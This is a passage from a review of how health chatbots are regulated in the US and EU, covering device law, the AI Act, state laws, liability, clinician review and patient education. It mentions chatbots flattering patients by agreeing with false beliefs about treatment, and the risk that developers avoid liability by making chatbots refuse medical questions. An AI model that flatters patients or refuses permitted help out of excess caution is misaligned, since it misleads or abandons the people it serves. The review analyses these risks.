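The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies much the same test. Under its preamble, general-purpose software is not a device even when a hospital uses it, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. Under Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, whether software is a device also depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends. Johan Ordish of the British regulator, the MHRA, applied this to LLMs in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). He wrote that an LLM is probably a device if a company adapts or markets it for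 medical use, but that a general-purpose LLM probably isn't if its developer makes no medical claims.

Two products can therefore run on the same model and give the same answer about a swollen leg, but only the one sold as a symptom checker is clearly a medical device. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry* quotes a lawyer who doubted that the FDA would ever regulate ChatGPT, because medicine is not its intended use. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI offers health features that draw on medical records. OpenAI has also published stories of ChatGPT recognising emergencies, and a regulator could treat these as evidence of a medical purpose despite the product's disclaimer.

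### The FDA's 2026 guidance

Congress has exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions. To be exempt, the software must:

1. not analyse medical images, or signals and repeated readings from a test or sensor;
2. work with medical information such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines;
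3. give its recommendations to a health care professional;
4. let that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A program that warns doctors about drug interactions can meet all four. A consumer chatbot can't, because it advises patients, and the FDA says software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. In practice, most chatbots avoid device rules because their developers disclaim any medical purpose and the FDA has long-standing policies of not enforcing the rules for many low-risk functions.

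The condition about checking comes close to a duty to disclose uncertainty. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, and identify any patient groups for whom its performance is untested or highly variable. It also recommends that each output flag missing or unexpected data. Developers can satisfy the law in other ways. Under the guidance, this help goes to doctors, who are best able to spot a doubtful answer, while users of a general chatbot get nothing comparable.

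Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA also won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may estimate a patient's future risk of heart disease for a doctor to consider. But a program that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours remains a fully regulated device, because the doctor would have little time to check it and automation bias increases under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that this policy can also cover tools that draft a radiologist's report, provided a professional is involved and the tool doesn't analyse the image.

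The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that a separate exemption covers software "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to disease. The FDA's January 2026 guidance somewhat widened the range of wearables that can qualify as wellness products. A chatbot that plans a week of walks is well within this exemption. If the user then mentions getting breathless on the walks and the chatbot calls it harmless, the conversation has moved from wellness to disease. A single message can cause this shift, but the law classifies software by its intended functions.

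### Generative AI and mental health at the FDA

On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health devices based on generative AI, meaning products intended to diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. Those are the tools most people in distress use. In December, Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025) noted that the FDA had not yet approved any generative AI tool for mental health.

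On 18 August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper with broader ideas, which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes. The discussion paper suggests grading a product's risk on two scales. The first is how much the software does by itself: giving information, directing someone's action, acting under a clinician's supervision, or acting alone. The second is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. A therapy chatbot that tells a suicidal user to sleep on it directs an action and could cause severe harm, so it would need strong evidence.

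That evidence would resemble a doctor's training. The software would first pass standard tests of knowledge and safety, and the developer would then confirm the results with real patients' messages, actors playing patients, or a trial run in which the output doesn't affect care. The Oxford trial shows why test scores alone are not enough. Lenz objects that the paper skips the basic question of how a developer should define acceptable performance for a product whose answers vary and whose model keeps changing.

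The FDA says its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is for discussion only and is not even draft guidance, so nothing in it is binding yet. The comment period closed on 19 October.

### European device classes and the AI Act

In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess most medical devices above the lowest risk class before sale. Under the current Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least in the second-lowest class, IIa, and is in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause death or serious deterioration in health. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal* (2025) describes a European Commission plan to put some software in lower classes, so that its makers would no longer need that assessment. The plan was still before the Council of the EU in mid-November 2026, according to BILL's legislative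 tracker, *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*.

A device's class also affects its duties under the EU's AI Act, which treats AI in a medical device as high-risk only if device law requires an outside assessment. Moving an app to the lowest class could therefore release it from both the assessment and the Act's high-risk requirements. Those requirements include standards for data quality, accuracy, human oversight and instructions that explain the system's limits. Annex III of the Act separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

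These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| AI Act rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on harmful manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
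| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is mainly due to late technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Products already on the market when the duties start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption could last a long time for a stable device, but will probably be short for a chatbot whose developer replaces the model every few months.

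### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act's ban on manipulation is already in force. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, stresses that all its conditions must hold together. In the wording that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, they are:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
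3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The person therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Unlike the philosophical accounts of manipulation, this ban requires significant harm. A clinic's chatbot that hides a statin's side effects to get a patient's agreement is deceiving the patient, which would be wrong under most of those accounts. But if the drug suits the patient and the worst result is some muscle pain, the harm may be too small for the ban to apply. The Act therefore leaves well-meant manipulation largely to medical ethics and consent law.

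It is harder to say whether the ban covers flattery. A chatbot that agrees with a cancer patient's false belief about treatment can distort the patient's decision and lead to death, and the ban covers unintended effects as well as intended ones. However, it applies only if the technique is subliminal or "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive. A developer could argue that the flattery emerged from training on human ratings and that nobody chose it. This defence would be less convincing if the company had measured the problem and released the product anyway, but the courts have not yet decided the question.

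A second ban covers AI that exploits a person's vulnerability. It has no requirement of a manipulative technique, but the other conditions still limit it:

1. The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour.
3. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

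Fear and recent illness are not on the list, although a long-term illness may count as a disability. Someone who has just found a lump may be easier to exploit than a healthy 70-year-old, yet only the 70-year-old has an obvious claim to this protection. Under Recital 29 of the Act, which helps courts interpret both bans, harm can build up over time. The bans should not affect ordinary advertising or lawful medical practice, such as psychological treatment with the patient's consent.

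The United States has no federal counterpart, but federal and state consumer law forbids deceptive claims. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Regulators can use consumer law to punish a company for overstating its product's accuracy, but the law is much less useful when the company makes no such claim and the answers merely sound confident.

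### Disclosure and US state laws

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required developers to make sure that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Most ChatGPT users already know, so the duty matters more for a clinic's messaging service. But it covers systems that interact with people directly, so it probably doesn't apply to a reply that an LLM drafts and a doctor sends.

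US states have written more specific rules. The table covers four that bear on health conversations:

| Law | In force since | Main rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois HB 1806 | August 2025 | Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Fines reach $10,000 per violation. |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Companion chatbots must reveal that they are AI if users could be misled, and must have a procedure for suicidal users. |
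| California AB 489 | January 2026 | An AI product may not suggest that a licensed clinician is giving its advice. |
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Clinics must label AI-generated messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a human. |

Illinois still lets therapists use AI for paperwork and some other support. The AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions, and a therapist must review any treatment plan it writes. The law exempts peer support and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. A company that advertises an "AI therapist" clearly breaks the law, but the developer of a general chatbot that discusses someone's depression for an hour may not, because the developer never offered therapy. Nevada and Utah also have laws on AI in mental health, and New York regulates companion chatbots.

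SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue for damages, so enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator. Its definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, which might include some general chatbots. AB 489 addresses characters that pose as doctors. Older licensing laws may also address them, and Pennsylvania is relying on one in its case against Character.AI.

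AB 3030 doesn't require a clinic to label a message that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. This exemption weakens the law, because a hurried clinician who skims the draft and clicks "send" may appear to have reviewed it, and the patient then gets a message that was neither carefully checked nor labeled. Still, review should make messages safer, and a label on every corrected draft might confuse patients.

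### Discrimination and data quality

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in US health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals and many doctors' practices. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include an LLM that a doctor consults. Since May 2025, health providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

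In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that protected gender identity but left the section on decision support tools in place. The ruling still narrows the protection that section offers, because some of the largest differences in the tests of demographic bias concerned transgender patients. Income and housing were never protected categories, so a model that sends homeless patients for needless psychiatric assessments may not violate the rule.

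The duty to look for tools that use race would also have missed the cost-prediction program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because race was not among its inputs. The general ban on discrimination still applied, but someone would first have had to discover the problem. The duty is hard to apply to LLMs because they have no fixed list of inputs, and a patient's race may appear anywhere in the notes or not at all. The rule also applies only to health providers, not to the developer of a chatbot that people use at home.

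To limit bias, the EU will require developers of high-risk AI systems to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and to examine the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. For AI in medical devices, this requirement starts in August 2028.

To check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a developer may need to know users' ethnicity, but EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of such data. The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows developers to use this sensitive data to find and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, is not enough. The developer must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it afterwards. Since July 2026 this permission has extended beyond high-risk systems, so the developer of a general chatbot could use it, though the article expressly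 creates no duty for that developer to check for bias.

### Who is liable for bad advice

When a patient is harmed, courts may have to decide whether the clinician, the clinic or the developer should pay. A clinician is negligent if their care falls below a reasonable professional standard, and using AI does not lower that standard. If an LLM drafts a message with the wrong dose and a doctor sends it, the doctor will probably be responsible much as if they had written it. As AI tools improve, a patient might also argue that a doctor was negligent for ignoring a tool's correct advice.

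A clinic is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It may also be at fault itself if it buys an unsuitable tool, fails to train staff, or expects them to approve the tool's drafts without enough time to read them. If a patient is harmed because a doctor rushed a review to keep up with the clinic's schedule, the patient may have a better case against the clinic than against the doctor.

When someone uses a chatbot at home, the developer is the obvious defendant. US product liability law can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective design or a missing warning, but courts have often hesitated to treat software or information as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. That early ruling doesn't bind other courts. The recent lawsuits against OpenAI over medical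 advice and drug use may clarify the law. Claimants must also show that the chatbot's answer caused the harm, which is difficult if the conversation is lost, as it was in the bromide case.

EU law will soon be more favourable to patients. A new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the product is too complex for the claimant to prove one. A company cannot use its terms of service to escape this liability.

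The directive may not settle whether wrong advice makes a chatbot defective. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes mere information, and a developer could argue that this includes a chatbot's answers. The better argument is probably that the software itself is defective, because it writes advice for one person and could have asked that person a question first.

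### One answer under US and EU law

Suppose a real user has the headache described in the Oxford trial, and a general chatbot tells them to lie down in a dark room, as GPT-4o told one participant. The user follows the advice and suffers lasting damage from a bleed around the brain.

| Rule | Does it cover the advice? |
| --- | --- |
| US and EU device law | Probably not, if the developer claims no medical purpose |
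| Illinois therapy law | No, because nobody offered therapy |
| California's AB 489 | Only if the chatbot implied that it was a licensed clinician |
| California's AB 3030 and Section 1557 | No, because no clinic or other health provider was involved |
| AI Act ban on manipulation | No, because a mistake is not a manipulative technique |
| AI Act duty to disclose AI | Yes, but the developer complied if the user knew it was AI |
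| US negligence and product liability law | Possibly, after the harm |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Possibly, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The AI Act also has rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include serious effects on public health. A pattern of missed emergencies among millions of users might qualify, but the duty gives injured individuals no remedy. In both Europe and the United States, users' main protection is therefore the ability to sue after they have been harmed.

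A hospital might put the same model on its website to tell patients how urgently they need care. Even if the advice about the headache stayed exactly the same, the software would have a medical purpose, so it would probably be a device in both the EU and the US. In the EU it would need an outside assessment, and from 2027 or 2028 it would also have to meet the high-risk duties. Section 1557 would apply to a US hospital that receives federal money. The hospital might take on the manufacturer's legal duties because it gave a general model a medical purpose, while the company that built the model could remain outside device law.

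### Lighter or stricter rules

One argument for lighter rules is that many people who ask a chatbot about their health can't easily see a doctor, and a product can't help them while it spends years in assessment. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, made this argument about mental health at the November 2025 meeting. She said generative AI devices "hold significant promise" in addressing the US mental health crisis, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Industry groups also object to the cost of complying with overlapping laws. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026) presents simpler device rules as good for patients' access and for European competitiveness. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus postponed the problem without fixing it.

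Device rules that are too strict can also lead to more health advice coming from products that nobody has assessed for it. A company that openly builds a symptom checker and tests it on patients takes on the full cost of regulation. A competitor can avoid that cost by writing "not for diagnosis" on a general chatbot that answers the same questions.

Supporters of stricter rules can point to how many people use health chatbots and to the emergencies that even newer ones missed in tests. Users can't tell from an answer how often a chatbot makes such errors, and lawsuits come too late for someone who has died. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the AI Act. The World Health Organization's guidance on large multimodal models, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024),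 similarly recommends that governments have a regulator assess and approve such models for health use, and require independent audits after release with results broken down by age, race and disability. The guidance is not binding on any country or company.

The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would get useful products to patients sooner, and it suits software that keeps changing. But Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade for other devices and has been reluctant to make it in practice. Monitoring also works only if someone learns what happened to the patient, and chatbot companies rarely find out whether a user's symptoms went away.

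A law could also regulate AI systems by their foreseeable use instead of their stated purpose. The EU has just done this for sexual images made without consent. From 2 December 2026, a company may not sell an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates them unless the system has reasonable safeguards, even if the company never intended that use. Health advice is at least as foreseeable a use of a general chatbot. The comparison is imperfect because refusing medical questions leaves people without help, while refusing to make such images deprives nobody of anything valuable. A foreseeability rule for health would therefore have to penalise needless refusals as well as dangerous answers, or developers would comply by having their chatbots tell everyone to see a doctor.

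## Safeguards in products, clinics and everyday use

The law protects users of general chatbots mainly after harm has occurred, so prevention depends largely on what developers, clinics and patients choose to do. Developers can do the most, because one change to a chatbot reaches every user, including people who have never thought about its limits.

### Asking before advising

People often leave out the symptom that matters, and a chatbot that advises immediately may then confidently address the wrong problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tests a short instruction meant to prevent this. On 28 July 2026, the researchers gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four cases that opened with a vague message, such as one from a patient who was vomiting and blamed food poisoning. In half of the runs, they also told the models to ask the few questions most likely to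 change the urgency, say plainly if the patient's plan was unsafe, recommend a level of care, and write a summary the patient could read to a clinician.

| What the model did | No instruction | With instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
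| Corrected an unsafe plan once the patient stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, so the real danger was ketoacidosis. Without the instruction to ask questions, OpenAI's model suggested toast, rice and bananas. With it, all three models asked questions first, but the instruction didn't guarantee the right questions, since only one model asked about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply.

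Because the scoring followed the instruction's own four steps and each case ran only once per model and condition, the table mostly shows that models follow the instruction. Google's randomised study of Fitbit users is stronger evidence that follow-up questions improve accuracy. But a tired or frightened person may give up answering questions before the advice arrives. When a message sounded alarming ("chest hurt"), all three models opened with emergency warnings even without the instruction, and in such cases the warnings should come first.

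### Handing emergencies to people

*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a fixed sequence of steps for when users mention suicide, self-harm or violence. The software acknowledges what the person said, estimates the danger, gives suitable crisis contacts and connects them to a human where one is available. For medicines, the paper recommends written rules that block dangerous doses and hand the user over to a human, so that safety doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on users realising they need help.

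Detecting emergencies is the weak point in handing users over to human help. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared when a suicidal patient's message also contained normal blood test results. Liu and Liu favour cautious thresholds for riskier products, which would catch more emergencies but also send more people to crisis staff who have limited time. A handover also requires someone who can respond. A clinic's chatbot can alert a nurse, while a general chatbot may be able to do little more than display a phone number.

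### Sources, flattery and advertising

Links to sources let a user check a claim instead of judging it by its tone. Liu and Liu recommend retrieval from selected authoritative sources, followed by an automatic check of the answer against structured medical knowledge. Selecting sources would exclude most stem cell clinics' websites. But the model can still misread a good source, and a link beside a sentence doesn't prove that the source supports it.

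Stating a specific doubt should help more than a standing disclaimer. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, depending on the scenario. The disclaimers' wording also varied, so the survey can't show which kind works best.

To limit flattery, developers can test whether a model keeps its correct answer when a patient repeats a mistake without offering new evidence. The test needs several messages because, in the experiments on unsafe beliefs, most models answered the first one safely. It should also include patients who are right, so that the model doesn't learn to dismiss everyone who disagrees.

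Keeping adverts visibly separate from answers addresses only part of the commercial risk. Liu and Liu warn that companies not covered by clinical privacy law could reuse health conversations for advertising, profiling or sale to data brokers. The two propose sorting conversations into four levels of sensitivity: general questions, mental health disclosures, crises, and long-term personal histories. Each level would have its own limits on storage and sharing, and a company could not override them with a blanket consent at sign-up. But software would have to scan every message to sort it, and Liu and Liu accept that doing this across a general chatbot could intrude on privacy.

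### Tests, audits and outside researchers

Developers could test before release whether a product helps people make better decisions, but few studies have examined this. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that most research on public information seeking graded the chatbot's answers or asked people about their own use, and little of it observed what people did. A trial like the Oxford one would fill this gap, though its results would apply only to the model tested. Liu and Liu therefore suggest that a new model, a rewritten prompt or a new link to personal data may call for a new independent assessment.

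One proposal for detecting inequity starts with counterfactual tests before release. After release, the developer would compare rates of unsafe advice and successful crisis handovers between groups, and investigate any gap above a set size. This monitoring matters because written test cases miss many problems, but it requires information about users' backgrounds. Audits by language need to report results for each language separately, since a good average can hide very poor answers in one language, such as Zulu.

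Outside researchers can check a company's claims only if they have access to the product. The Australian critics of the ChatGPT Health study, for example, had to test other models. Companies also change models without changing the interface. One model in the July 2026 test was identified only as "chat-latest", a label that OpenAI can point at a different model at any time, so nobody can be sure of repeating the result. Access to fixed versions would solve this. To keep evaluators independent of the companies they assess, Liu and Liu suggest paying them through an industry levy or regulators' fees, though most such arrangements would need new legislation.

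### Whether clinicians catch errors in drafts

When an LLM drafts a reply to a patient, the chance that a wrong message goes out depends on how often the clinician misses an error:

$$P(\text{wrong message sent}) = P(\text{draft wrong}) \times P(\text{clinician misses it} \mid \text{draft wrong})$$

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that when Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages, the reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of them. The rate was about the same for false statements and omissions. At that rate, if 10% of drafts hypothetically contained an error, about 7% of the messages sent would still contain one.

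Review worked better in other settings. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses. They usually spotted these hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they used the model. Those figures may leave out hallucinations that no cardiologist noticed. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this error, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition.

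Portal messages are probably harder to check than any of these. An LLM's mistakes read smoothly, unlike speech recognition errors, which often make no sense in context. A doctor writing a discharge note is already working through the record of that visit, but a doctor answering a routine message may have to open the record to see that the draft is wrong.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that a second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers miss different cases. If a doctor and a model each miss 10% of dangerous cases independently, both miss the same case 1% of the time. If the same unusual symptoms fool them both, they may miss the same 10%, and the second review adds nothing. Official guidance consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies where to put it or how to tell whether it works.

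Clinicians often discard or heavily edit the replies that AI drafts for them. In a 16-week Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and started from the draft in 58% of them. They kept more than a tenth of the suggested text in only 227 messages, about a quarter of the total. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that uptake in real clinics was low, drafts almost always needed editing and time savings were inconsistent. Heavy editing can improve a message, but it removes much of the reason for buying the tool, so a clinic may press its staff to edit less.

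Clinicians sometimes need to add missing questions to a model's draft as well as correct its text. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* found that drafts often failed to ask appropriate follow-up questions, in a system that had access to patients' medications but not their clinic notes.

### Helping reviewers do better

Bad advice from a language model can mislead even doctors with general training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. Those given GPT-4o suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given error-free ones, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so it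 can't show whether the course helped.

Warnings about the particular case seem more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Some physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three different LLMs. They scored significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations. But half of the recommendations were wrong, which favours anything that makes physicians more cautious. The traffic-light rating would also miss an error if the three LLMs made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

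Software can check AI-drafted messages to patients before a clinician opens them. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an LLM checker that agreed with physicians much better when it could look up local records. But omissions are especially hard to detect automatically. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight simple checker designs on pairs of clinical notes, one flawed and one correct, where chance performance was 50%. The checkers scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing.

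Two improved methods caught 24.6% and 36.9% of the omissions, and wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of correct notes. One lists the facts in the consultation, then looks for each in the note. A clinician could try something similar by deciding what a reply must contain before reading the draft.

How clinicians edit an LLM's text also matters. In Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), *Editing with AI*, nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the LLM what to change took them less effort than editing the text themselves, but it was less precise and introduced errors. Clinics that want the precision of direct editing have to allow time for it. *From model failure to system harm* cites an argument that, for oversight, a clinician must not only be present but also have knowledge, room to think and the authority to intervene.

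### Disclosure, responsibility and incident reports

Telling patients that AI helped write a message lets them question it. They are unlikely to guess correctly on their own. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which health professionals correctly identified GPT-3.5's replies 73% of the time, but doctors' replies only 50% of the time.

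Telling people that AI was involved in health advice can change how much they trust it without helping them judge it. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) cites a study in which 116 parents rated ChatGPT's text as more trustworthy than text by paediatric experts, and surveys in which people became more sceptical once they knew AI was involved. An AI label would be more useful if it also showed patients whether a clinician had checked the message and how to reach one.

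A patient who receives a wrong message needs someone to correct it. In *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang and Xu (2026) recommend that clinics assign complaints, corrections and human review to specific teams or committees, and keep a record of each draft with the clinician's changes. The record could show, for example, that one department sends nearly every draft unedited. Assigning responsibility fails if the people responsible have no time or power to change anything.

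Liu and Liu apply incident reporting to a hypothetical mental health app for people aged 13 to 25. After a critical incident, the company would suspend the affected feature within 24 hours where possible, notify regulators within 72 hours where required, and have an independent board find the cause. Users would keep access to crisis contacts throughout. Like most incident reporting, this depends on someone connecting the harm to the advice, which took days in the bromide case.

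Staff may also hide their use of unapproved chatbots. Moëll and Sand Aronsson suggest anonymous surveys, so that staff can report this use without being punished, and an approved tool that is easier to use than a private one. These reporting schemes are sensible, but none of the three papers tests whether they reduce harm.

### What patients can do

A useful question about symptoms includes the person's age, where the problem is, how bad it is, when it started and whether it is getting worse. It should also mention long-term illnesses, medicines, pregnancy, and recent surgery or travel, even if they seem irrelevant. Users can ask the chatbot to request any missing details before it answers. It is better not to suggest a diagnosis, because the model may simply agree with it. The message should not include names or identity numbers.

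The answers most worth verifying are those that would lead someone to start, stop or change a medicine, ignore a test result, or put off care. A pharmacist, a clinician or an official health website is a better check than asking the same chatbot again, because a model can repeat its mistake. An explanation of a medical term usually needs less checking.

People should contact emergency services or a crisis line rather than a chatbot if they have chest pain, trouble breathing, signs of a stroke, a sudden severe headache, heavy bleeding or thoughts of suicide. Anyone who is getting rapidly worse should do the same, whatever a chatbot said earlier.

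Moëll and Sand Aronsson advise patients to ask for explanations ("Explain X") rather than a diagnosis ("Do I have Z?"). That is safer, but it rules out much of what people want. *CARE-Bench* cites KFF's finding that 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### Whether teaching changes behaviour

The best trial of such teaching is *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025). In late 2024 the researchers randomly assigned Australian ChatGPT users without a university education to watch a short animation, see a set of images with similar content, or see neither. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try), and the researchers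 analysed results from 592 of them.

| Measure | Animation | Images | No teaching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would ask lower-risk questions, such as what a blood test measures | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Would ask higher-risk questions, such as whether to see a doctor | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (out of 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The teaching made people more selective, which is better than making them wary of everything. But Ayre and colleagues measured intentions, not behaviour, immediately after the lesson. The lesson also told participants which questions were riskier, so the scores partly measure how well they remembered it. It is uncertain whether avoiding those questions leads to better care, since the Oxford participants who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those who didn't.

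Warnings may have little effect on the uses that involve the most attachment. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, detailed risk cards shifted people's preference between LLMs and ordinary search for medical questions and for help with a condition, but people still preferred LLMs for emotional companionship. The clearest evidence that a warning changes what people do still comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people answered more accurately when particular LLM answers included "I'm not sure".

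Existing courses may not teach much. *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance* surveyed 9,337 people who had heard of AI chatbots, of whom 12.5% had taken some training. When asked what these chatbots were, 43% thought that human intelligence powered them. People with training were about as likely to define them correctly (54%) as people without it (53%). This was a survey, not a trial, and the courses probably varied widely. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, researchers also have no validated test of these skills, and the usual questionnaire on digital health, from 2006, asks people how competent they feel.

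### Three proposals for governing health chatbots

The papers by Moëll and Sand Aronsson, Yang and Xu, and Liu and Liu, all in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, recommend many of the same measures. They differ mainly in whom they rely on.

| Proposal | Central idea | Who does most of the work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moëll and Sand Aronsson | People will use LLMs, so make that use less harmful | Patients and clinicians, who verify answers | Checking often fails |
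| Yang and Xu | Keep watching how people rely on LLMs once use is routine | Hospitals and clinics | Offers little to someone at home |
| Liu and Liu | Certify health products by what they can do | Developers, platforms and regulators | Needs new institutions and laws |

Moëll and Sand Aronsson borrow the idea of harm reduction from public health, where needle exchanges reduce infections among people who inject drugs without requiring them to stop. They are the most optimistic about the benefits of LLMs, and they also count the harm of not using them. They cite the case of a four-year-old with a spinal condition that 17 doctors failed to diagnose before an LLM suggested it. They also trust human review the most, saying it "can guarantee safe deployments". The message-drafting experiment contradicts this, since physicians missed most of the planted errors.

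Yang and Xu argue that institutions must organise the checking of health advice from models and not rely mainly on informed individuals, because clinicians short of time and patients without expertise cannot reliably contest what a model tells them. Their paper is purely conceptual, and many of the measures it proposes need a clinic to carry them out.

Liu and Liu's most valuable idea is to certify a product by what it can do instead of how it is marketed. A chatbot that assesses symptoms would be subject to the rules for symptom assessment, even if its terms said "not for diagnosis". This would close the largest gap in current device law. They present the idea as a concept that still needs testing. However, their framework focuses on dedicated health products, and early users of ChatGPT Health had most of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT.

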